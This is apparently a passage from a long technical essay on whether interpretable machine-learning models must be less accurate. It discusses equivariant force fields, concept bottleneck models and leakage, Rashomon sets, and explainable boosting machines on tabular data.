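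AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, is not equivariant. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit, so they used data augmentation instead. The developers of a system for predicting the shapes of small molecules made the same choice.

*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further by using only general-purpose transformer blocks, without AlphaFold 2's pair representations or triangular updates, and learning the symmetries from its training data. Its developers say the largest version, with 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard folding tests. Some knowledge of proteins remains in the loss, which includes a term that penalises errors in the predicted distances between neighbouring atoms.

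This history fits the bitter lesson, but the systems differ in many ways besides symmetry, so we can't tell from it how much the symmetry mattered. SimpleFold is good evidence that a network can predict protein structures well without specialised geometry. But its results are competitive rather than better, so they don't show that the geometry was holding AlphaFold 2 back.

### Force fields

Force fields allow a closer comparison, because researchers have trained many networks on the same data. A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists can calculate both from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow and has to be repeated at every step when simulating a molecule's motion. A network trained on the results of these calculations, called a machine-learned interatomic potential, is much faster. The public dataset Open Molecules 2025 contains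 about 100 million such results.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on 34 million of these molecules and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. The last column of the table follows from their exponents.

| Network | Geometry built in | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
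| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.403 | 6 times |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result is stronger than that of Brehmer and colleagues, who found that symmetry lowered the loss by a constant factor. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, networks with more built-in geometry improve faster as compute increases, so their lead grows. The pattern also held when they measured training time in hours, so it doesn't depend on counting nominal FLOPs. They conclude that designers shouldn't leave models to learn symmetries themselves, especially at large scale.

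They also tried to get the same benefit without changing the architecture. In one test, they trained for 100 epochs (passes) on 1% of the data. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted, and augmentation prevented this, but the exponent only returned to about 0.14 and the gap to eSEN kept growing. In another, they added a soft constraint, a penalty on errors for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network made better use of limited data, but its compute exponent didn't change, and each training example took six times as much compute.

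Symmetry alone can't explain the table, though. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents run from 0.173 to 0.403, probably because the better ones use richer descriptions of geometry. The unconstrained network may also be a weak representative of its kind. It was a simple message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, and it got worse when the researchers added layers. They had left out ordinary transformers because training became unstable as the models grew. Every model also had to fit in the memory of a single 40-gigabyte processor.

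Larger transformer-based networks have done much better without built-in rotational symmetry. Qu and colleagues, from Meta and Berkeley, built one called AllScAIP. They trained it with and without two additions that supply information about angles and distances, using two network sizes and two amounts of data. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, and force errors in meV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

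| Parameters | Training examples | Energy error, with / without | Force error, with / without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | 4 million | 1.46 / 1.75 | 9.35 / 10.21 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 1.16 / 1.25 | 6.88 / 7.55 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 0.85 / 0.98 | 6.61 / 7.22 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 0.67 / 0.64 | 5.10 / 5.23 |

Removing the additions raised the energy error by 20% in the smallest setting but lowered it slightly in the largest, although a software bug inflated the energy errors of all the models in the study. The force error rose by about 9% or 10% in the three smaller settings and by under 3% in the largest. So the benefit of built-in geometry shrank with scale, as the bitter lesson predicts. For energy, it shrank when either the network or the dataset grew, but for forces it shrank only when both did. The larger network also ran more than three times as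 fast without the additions.

AllScAIP doesn't enforce rotational equivariance with or without the additions, so this isn't quite a test of symmetry. The comparison with eSEN, which does enforce it, is more relevant. On the full dataset, a medium-sized AllScAIP had a lower energy error than the medium-sized eSEN (0.64 against 0.84) but a higher force error (5.24 against 4.76).

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found a similar balance. Their network, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry. On a test of predicting which materials are stable, a version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924, while eSEN scored 0.925. On a set of small molecules, PET predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces more accurately in five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, but each epoch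 took less compute, so Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total compute was about the same.

*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests an even plainer design, an unmodified transformer that receives raw coordinates and isn't told which atoms are neighbours. With a billion parameters, the transformer was competitive with a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same compute.

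These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the lead from symmetry keeps growing. If it did, the unconstrained networks should have fallen far behind at this size. The most likely explanation is that the exponent of 0.142 applies to one simple network, not to unconstrained networks in general. But nobody has yet measured exponents for PET, AllScAIP and eSEN under the same conditions, and PET and AllScAIP have no clear overall lead. The evidence suggests that built-in rotational symmetry is optional for a large force field, but not that it limits accuracy.

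### Which symmetries a network can learn

AllScAIP still has much physics built in. Moving a molecule or listing its atoms in a different order doesn't change the predicted energy. The model also conserves energy and gives two distant copies of a molecule twice the energy of one. Designers have dropped built-in rotational symmetry but kept most of the other constraints, and Bigi and colleagues explain why with a rough calculation.

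They estimate how many altered copies of each example a network would need to learn a symmetry from augmentation. They assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, and that only atoms within 4 ångströms matter. For rotations, covering a sphere of radius 4 with patches of side 0.1 takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 copies. That is feasible, particularly since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in different orientations. Reflection takes only one extra copy. But covering every order in which 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits, and covering every position of a molecule would take infinitely many.

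The calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that a network can't generalise from some orders to others. Kreiman and colleagues report that their transformer became insensitive to the order of the atoms during training. They don't recommend leaving this property out of the design in practice, though, because it is so easy to build in.

Networks can learn rotational symmetry very accurately. Qu and colleagues predicted the forces in 1,000 structures before and after a random rotation, applied the same rotation to the first predictions, and compared the directions of the two sets. AllScAIP scored 0.68 before training, where 1 means perfect agreement. After training it scored 0.9999, the same as the established model they compared it with.

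Learned equivariance may not come from a network's size. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured how equivariant the hidden layers of image networks had become. Some kinds of data augmentation increased equivariance, but so did making the network smaller. They suggest that equivariant features arise from a need to compress representations. If that is right, a large network with spare capacity may have less need to learn a symmetry and so depend more on the data to learn it.

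A learned symmetry can also fail in ways that an average error doesn't reveal. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium. Its atoms form a cubic pattern at high temperatures, but this pattern is unstable in calculations that ignore heat. In an equivariant model, the forces in the pattern cancel exactly, so a search for the lowest-energy arrangement that starts from this pattern never leaves it. PET's slight asymmetries pushed the atoms into a different pattern. Leaving an unstable structure may be an advantage, but it could cause errors in software that relies on the original symmetry.

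When they ran such searches on 256,963 crystal structures, 70% kept their original symmetry by a strict test and 88% by a looser one. With a faster version of the model, which doesn't guarantee conservation of energy, only 16% passed the strict test. Chemists can reduce this loss of symmetry by averaging predictions over many rotations, which takes longer, or by removing the forces that would break a known symmetry, but an equivariant network needs neither step.

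### Symmetry and explanation

Built-in symmetry guarantees something about how a network behaves, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Suppose the chemist wants to know why an equivariant force field predicts that a molecule will bend. The symmetry guarantees that the prediction doesn't depend on the molecule's orientation, and the chemist may know that certain hidden values behave as vectors. But the architecture doesn't determine what those vectors represent. As with the rotated units in the hospital's network, training could equally have stored mixtures of the vectors and adjusted the next layer's weights to give the same forces. The mixtures also rotate with the molecule, so equivariance doesn't favor the vectors that are easier to interpret.

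An equivariant network can therefore be as hard to interpret as any other. Symmetry did help people interpret the particle-physics network PELICAN, but it also made that network less complex, and eSEN's directional features are not simple.

Kieval nevertheless gives such constraints a role in scientific understanding. Scientists usually learn from a model by reasoning about its parts. For example, a physicist who uses a spring to represent a chemical bond can ask what happens if the spring is stiffer, then draw a conclusion about a stronger bond. This requires interpreting the model's parts in light of what scientists know about the real system, which philosophers call characterization. With a generic neural network, scientists skip this step and read off the prediction.

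Scientists can't say what each unit in a network means, but Kieval argues that theoretically motivated constraints on what the network can learn partly make up for this. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization". If the constraints fit what scientists know about the system, they give some reason to believe that the network's representations track real structure, and more reason than a generic architecture would, although later evidence could overturn that belief. Kieval concedes that the content of the representations remains largely inaccessible, so the argument can help scientists decide when to trust a network but doesn't give them a way to interpret it.

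The pathway networks are a difficult case for this argument. Biologists had good theoretical reasons for the wiring, yet random wiring usually predicted as well, and some of P-NET's importance scores reflected the wiring more than the disease. Kieval could answer that an incomplete database doesn't fit its subject well enough, but then scientists need independent evidence of the fit before they can rely on the constraint. Such evidence exists for rotational symmetry, and it gives chemists reason to believe that the predicted forces rotate correctly. It gives them hardly any reason to believe that a unit in the network tracks electric charge.

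Kieval's view also needs testing on generic networks, where it gives scientists less reason to expect real structure. Kreiman and colleagues looked for such structure in their transformer by examining attention, the weights that control how much each atom's representation draws on every other atom's. In early layers, attention fell off roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between two atoms, as electrostatic force does. In later layers, it fell off roughly as 1/r, like electrostatic energy. Early attention also dropped away at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of physics-based networks usually stop counting atoms as neighbours. The network learned this range without having it built in, and in later layers attention extended further when an atom had few others nearby.

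The resemblance to electrostatics could be partly a coincidence, because attention isn't a force, these curves are averages, and some parts of the network attended more to distant atoms than to near ones. Kreiman and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled experiment. They gave real molecular shapes artificial energies that depended on distance as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, and trained a transformer on each set. The exponent they recovered from the attention was larger when the true exponent was larger. It was far from the true value with little data and got closer as they increased the data and the size of the network, but it remained slightly too low.

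Kieval objects that methods for inspecting a network explain the network and not necessarily the world. The experiment with invented laws partly answers this objection, because the researchers knew the true law and could check their findings against it. With a real molecule, a chemist would still need a separate reason to think that an attention pattern corresponds to something physical.

Kieval's comparison may still hold for two networks whose internals nobody has examined. A chemist has more reason to trust the one that can't break a known law. Once researchers have examined the internals of both, their findings should count for more than the design. A direct test would apply the same analysis to an equivariant network and an unconstrained one trained on the same molecules, and check which network's internal values more closely match known physical quantities.

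## What does it cost to make a network decide through named concepts?

Designers can give a network's hidden values known meanings, which built-in symmetry doesn't do, by listing concepts such as "red wing" or "bone spur" and training one unit to match each. If the network must predict from those units alone, a person can read the grounds for a decision as a list of named quantities. This method requires someone to label the concepts in the training data, and the list must include enough concepts for the task.

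### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to make an ordinary network predict through named concepts. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept. The network then has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction. Each training image comes with a label y, such as a bird's species, and the correct concept values c. The concept loss L_C measures how far g(x) is from c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from y.

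Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train such a network. Independent training fits g to the concept labels, trains f on the correct concept values, and then connects the two. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on the scores g produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

In the first two methods, the task loss never changes g, so nothing in training pushes the scores to encode anything except the concepts. In joint training, the task loss does change g, and as λ approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary training.

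### Accuracy on birds and X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested these models on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the task was to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the photographs, the task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers had labelled the bird concepts, often inconsistently, so for each concept the researchers gave every bird of a species the most common label for that species.

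| Training method | X-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the last row is the best comparison because it was trained on the same concept labels but didn't have to base its predictions on them. Compared with that network, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on birds and made almost no difference on X-rays.

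The bottleneck also saved data on the X-rays, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the examples. Koh and colleagues give a partial explanation using linear regression. They assume that k concepts determine the target apart from noise, and that d input measurements determine the concepts apart from noise. As the number of examples grows, the independent bottleneck's estimation error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

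(σ_Y²·k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the target and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 measurements, a target noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. So concepts save the most data when they are few and people can label them reliably. The birds had 112 concepts with noisy labels, and there the ordinary network was more accurate than the independent and sequential models at every training set size.

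Bottlenecks can also help when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48–50%. Many species share each concept, so the background is a poor clue to whether a concept applies to a bird.

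Koh and colleagues have another result that bears on claim A. They tried to recover the X-ray concepts from the ordinary network by taking the best weighted sum of its hidden values. The recovered grades correlated with the radiologists' grades at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Training for accuracy alone had left the concepts in the network, but in a form that was harder to recover.

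### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see what the network then predicts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the correct values. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain took several corrections, partly because the researchers picked the concepts at random. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people attend to.

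Independently trained models improved most when researchers corrected their concepts, because f had learned from correct values. But one jointly trained X-ray model, with λ = 0.01, got slightly worse when given the correct concepts, so its scores evidently represented something other than the concepts they were named after.

### Missing concepts

Suppose that 20% of a collection's images belong to pairs of equally common species with identical concepts. For example, two species might both have red wings and short beaks and differ only in a tail marking that nobody listed. Given only the correct concepts, f can do no better than guess between the two, so it gets half of these images wrong. Even if it gets all the others right, its accuracy can't exceed 90%. In general, the limit is

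Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c),

which means taking each combination of concepts, choosing its most common label, and adding up how often that choice is right. More photographs don't raise the limit, because it is approximation error, like the additive model's error on XOR. Only another concept would help, and an expert has to think of it and someone has to label it.

Koh and colleagues ran into this problem with the X-rays. The original scale ran from 0 to 4, but radiologists had graded most of the concepts only for patients who reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers followed earlier work and set these concepts to zero. The concepts then couldn't separate most grade 0 X-rays from grade 1 X-rays, so the researchers merged the two grades. The finding that the bottleneck did not reduce performance therefore comes from a version of the task that they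 had adjusted to fit the concepts. They also dropped eight concepts, including cysts, that appeared in too few X-rays to learn.

On the adjusted task, the concepts were nearly sufficient. When Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, gave the final part of the model the correct values of all ten concepts, its error was only 0.16. Most of the bottleneck's error of about 0.42 must have come from predicting the concepts from the image.

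### Leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues then trained X-ray models with only one concept each, which should have made them much worse. An "oracle" given the correct value of the same concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independently trained models had similar errors, from 0.58 to 0.79. But the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts.

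A correct grade for one concept doesn't contain that much information about the disease, so the joint models' score must have included something else, a problem called leakage. A paper by Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to the same problem in 2021, and several later methods for measuring leakage build on these early studies.

The two red-winged species show why joint training causes it. Suppose the network scores "red wing" at 0.90 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, but f can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.95.

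With the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, the loss for a concept that is present is −ln s, where s is its score. Lowering the first species' score from 0.99 to 0.90 therefore adds about 0.095 to its concept loss, or 0.048 averaged over both species. The task loss for these birds falls from ln 2, or 0.69, to almost nothing, because f can now distinguish them. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 15. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the birds. Even a very large λ might not prevent leakage, because the network could instead give the two species scores of 0.98 and 0.99, and λ would then have to exceed about 140.

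Now suppose a person confirms that a bird of the first species has a red wing and raises the score to 0.99. The network then wrongly changes its answer to the second species, even though the correction was right.

Leakage is more direct evidence of a conflict between performance and explanation than most of the evidence for claim A. The joint and independent models had the same architecture, images and concept labels, but differed in whether the task loss could change the concept scores. When it could, the scores became more useful for the task, but their names described them less accurately. The conflict isn't inevitable, because leakage couldn't improve performance if the listed concepts contained everything relevant to the task and the network predicted them perfectly.

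Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at which pixels most affected each bird concept. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" didn't depend particularly on the leg. This happened with independent training too, so leakage from the task loss can't be the only cause. One likely reason is that all birds of a species had the same labels, so any clue to the species was also a clue to its leg colour. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the methods for finding important pixels may not suit these models.

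### Measuring leakage

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a network that classifies people in photographs as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a, b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For concept i, with correct value cᵢ and score ĉᵢ, the leakage is

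max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. Among the two red-winged species, the correct value of "red wing" reveals nothing about the species, while the leaky score reveals it completely, so the leakage is 1. A second measure records whether the scores contain too much information about one another.

Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on artificial images of simple shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the task, but the leakage measures distinguished them. When the researchers supplied the correct concept values, the first model did as well as it should have, while the second fell 67 percentage points short.

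Across models trained on the bird photographs, leakage about the label correlated at 0.72 with this kind of shortfall. On images of skin lesions the correlation was only 0.49, so the measure is a rough guide. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

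In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models often learned the task badly. The researchers also attribute leakage to missing concepts, to scores that can hold more information than the labels, and to an f too simple for the task. For instance, if a diagnosis depends on an XOR of two concepts and f can only add them up, joint training can lower the loss by storing the XOR in one of the scores.

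They describe how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model stores clues about spread in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects that score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

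A hard bottleneck is the surest way to prevent leakage from the task loss. It combines independent training with concepts rounded to yes or no. But rounding turns scores of 0.90 and 0.99 both into 1, so f receives the same input for the two species and the 90% limit returns.

### Concept embeddings and side channels

One attempt to get past the limit while keeping the concepts is the concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. As Parisini and colleagues explain, the network computes two lists for each concept from the image, v⁺ for the concept being present and v⁻ for its being absent, and a probability p that it is present. It passes the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻ to f. A person can correct the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. During training, the designers make these corrections at random so that the network learns to respond to them.

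These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who introduced them in 2022, presented them as a way beyond the trade-off. Parisini and colleagues disagree, arguing that the models favour accuracy over interpretability. Even after a person sets p to 1, v⁺ depends on the image, so it can differ between the two red-winged species. The person has confirmed that the wing is red without learning what else v⁺ contains. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that these models may be less interpretable than the standard kind because they have more room for leakage.

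Corrections are also a less reliable test for leakage in concept embedding models. A standard bottleneck model that gets worse when given correct concepts must have leakage, but Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models with more leakage may respond better to corrections.

A side channel explicitly lets the network use information outside the named concepts. The prediction becomes f(c, u), where c contains the concept scores and u is an unlabelled summary of the image. The tail marking can then influence the prediction without passing through "red wing". But Koh and colleagues point out that u may also contain information about the wing, so a person who corrects "red wing" may change only part of the wing information the network uses. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classifies side channels as a direct route for leakage. Side channels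 resemble the unlabelled units in some pathway networks.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, make the boldest claim for side channels. They write that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design".

They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and set three conditions for a model to be interpretable to that user. Its concept scores must rise and fall when the user's judgments would. Its output may change only when a concept changes. It must combine concepts in a form the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

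They accept that these conditions alone can reduce accuracy. If Z is the input, C the concepts and Ŷ the prediction, then

I(Y, Ŷ) ≤ I(Y, C) ≤ I(Y, Z),

because no calculation on the concepts can recover what they leave out. In the example with the 90% limit, and assuming that the images fully identify the species, the concepts lose one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) on a fifth of the images, or 0.2 bits on average.

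To recover the lost performance, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual, r, so that the prediction is F(c) + r(z), where F is the readable part, c is the concepts and z is the input. The residual is a side channel with two restrictions. The first, isolation, requires that training r never alters F. They train F on its own loss and train r only to correct F's errors. Without isolation, r might learn the task first and leave F with little to learn. The second, consistency, requires that correcting a concept changes the full model's output by exactly as much as it changes F's.

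For the two red-winged species, F gives each an equal chance, and r determines which one is predicted. This improves on leakage, because "red wing" keeps its meaning and anyone can switch off r to see what the concepts contribute. But the choice between the species is still unexplained. Using r also breaks the second condition, since two images with the same concepts now get different predictions. Barbiero and colleagues say their model meets that condition, which is true of F but not of the full prediction.

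Their experiments support this. They trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts, and compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. A plain bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding the restricted residual closed most of the gap, though the paper's abstract says that such models match ordinary ones. Perplexity returned to about the plain bottleneck's level when the residual was switched off, so the accurate version of the model relied heavily on the residual, which nobody can interpret.

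The restrictions did make the concepts more useful for control. With an unrestricted side channel, changing a concept had about a third of the effect that it had in the plain bottleneck. With the restricted residual, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted channel.

The argument rests on this construction and on the information inequality, and neither shows that a fully readable model can be as accurate as an ordinary one. An earlier theorem in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) doesn't show it either. The paper calls a model interpretable if a user, given the same input in the user's own terms, would reach the same answer. Checking this for every image of 100 black or white pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, or about 10³⁰, while checking every combination of ten yes-or-no concepts takes 1,024. For this shortcut to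 work, the theorem requires that the concepts be fewer than the inputs, keep nearly all the information relevant to the task, and translate correctly into the user's terms. It therefore assumes a sufficient list of concepts, which experts often lack.

### Where the concepts come from

The Standard Interpretable Model takes the user's vocabulary as given. Barbiero and colleagues extracted the 623 concepts for their language models automatically, and many designers of image models now similarly use a model trained on both pictures and text to label the concepts. This could remove much of the labelling work. The bird collection, for example, came with 312 labels for each photograph, about 3.7 million in all, before Koh and colleagues filtered them.

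Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models, CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, on the concept "red". They made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger shades of red and checked whether each model ranked them correctly. All three made many mistakes and usually disagreed with one another. Moondream2 and Qwen2 could change their answer when the order of the same two images was reversed.

The researchers then corrected Moondream2 without retraining it. They generated reference images in order of redness, matched each test image to the reference with the most similar representation in Moondream2's image encoder, and ranked the test images in the order of their matching references. The ranking was perfect, so the encoder had represented redness well enough, and the errors probably arose when the model turned that representation into an answer. But the method needs reference images in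 the right order. A computer can generate these for redness, but a pathologist would have to rank real examples of tumours by aggressiveness, which is again a form of expert labelling.

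## Must a readable model be less accurate?

Concept bottlenecks need labelled concepts because a single pixel means nothing to a person. In a table of patient records, each column already has a name, such as age or blood pressure, and a model can use the columns directly. Readable models should therefore have their best chance of matching the accuracy of neural networks on data like these. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether they can.

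### The dispute

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in a 2001 paper, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures". He had developed random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A forest is usually more accurate than a single tree, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods and that simple, interpretable functions don't make the most accurate predictors.

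In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that many later papers copied. The chart put neural networks at the end with high performance and low explainability, and decision trees at the opposite end. It was a sketch and didn't plot measurements.

Cynthia Rudin criticised the chart in a 2019 paper. She urged people to stop explaining black boxes (models whose workings people can't follow directly) in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that when data are structured and have meaningful columns, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, but a list of three rules was about as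 accurate. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) defines the trade-off as the claim that, for some real tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. This claim is hard to test. A readable model that performs worse in a comparison may just be a poor one, so the result doesn't show that the trade-off was necessary. The three rules can't refute the claim either, because they concern only one task, and the claim is only that the trade-off holds for some.

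### Rashomon sets

Rudin's more general argument starts from Breiman's own observation that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 measurements for a regression, and many of the resulting models may have an error within 1% of the lowest.

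The Rashomon set contains every model in a function class F whose loss is within ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where L is the loss, f* is the best model in the class and ε is the extra loss that the user will accept. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. They measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the whole function class that falls in the set.

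An invented example with a single weight shows why the size of the Rashomon set matters. Suppose the weight w can be anything from 0 to 1 and the loss is 0.1 + (w − 0.537)². Call a model simple if its weight has only one decimal place, like the round numbers in a risk score that a doctor adds up by hand. If the user accepts an extra loss of 0.0025, the Rashomon set runs from 0.487 to 0.587 and includes the simple weight 0.5. Any interval this wide includes a simple weight, wherever the best weight lies. If the user accepts an extra loss of only 0.0001, the set runs from 0.527 to 0.547 and contains no simple weight.

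So the argument requires that the good models fill a large enough region and that simple models lie close to every part of it. The first condition is plausible for data like Rudin's. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on events that no court record contains, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many other models do nearly as well. Semenova and colleagues later argued that noisy data tend to produce larger Rashomon sets. A clear photograph of a bird, however, contains almost everything needed to identify the species, so a good model has more room to outperform a simple one.

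Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no independent reason to expect that every domain has a large set of accurate models, or that a large set will include a simple one. They point to image recognition and language processing, where researchers tried for decades to write useful features by hand and failed to reach adequate performance. Networks that learned their own features then did much better. People can recognise a dog at once but can't describe what they look for in terms of pixels, and even if they could describe some of the features, there might be too many to program by hand. Decades of unsuccessful searching are evidence against a simple model for images, though they don't prove that none exists.

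Even where a simple model exists, the argument doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem. Crook and colleagues also point out that a model of a readable type can still be unreadable. For example, nobody can understand a decision tree with thousands of branches.

### Additive models and boosting machines

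The most successful readable models for tables are generalised additive models, which the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. They put the additive sum described earlier on a scale that suits the outcome:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve for one column. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts a probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, so the terms can be added without producing an impossible probability.

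Suppose a hospital's model starts from −3.0 and adds 1.2 for a patient's age, 0.4 for blood pressure and −0.3 for asthma. The total is −1.7, which corresponds to a 15% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.4 and the risk 20%. The contributions add up to exactly what the model computed, which isn't guaranteed with a post-hoc explanation such as LIME's.

The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, is a modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns the curves. It fits a small decision tree to the current errors using only one column, adds the result to that column's curve, and moves to the next column. It cycles through the columns many times so that no single column gets all the credit for information it shares with the others. It then looks for pairs of columns that interact and adds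 a term for each useful pair, which a person can view as a coloured grid. These terms let the model represent patterns such as XOR that a purely additive model can't. Finally, it repeats the training on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

XGBoost, a widely used black box, also adds up small decision trees, but each tree can combine several columns. Liyanage and Thayasivam list the AUC (the measure used for P-NET) of both methods and two older ones on three public datasets.

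| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Boosting machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The readable model matches or beats XGBoost on all three datasets. However, the figures come from the documentation of the package that provides the boosting machine, and three datasets are too few to generalise from. Liyanage and Thayasivam retrained the boosting machine themselves and got similar results, with an AUC of 0.887 for heart disease.

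They also produced what looks like a small example of the Rashomon effect. For the income task, they chose the training settings again, this time penalising models that predicted high incomes for different shares of men and women. The AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928, but sex dropped from the fourth most important column to the tenth. The two models had almost the same accuracy but relied on sex to very different degrees. The second wasn't necessarily fairer, because the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, which reveals their sex.

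The number of columns limits how readable an additive model can be. A doctor could look through 50 curves in an afternoon. The hospital with 20,000 gene measurements would have 20,000 curves and almost 200 million possible pairs. The model would still be additive, but the hospital would have to discard most of the genes before anyone could read it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of how readability can help is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of about 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate method that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk.

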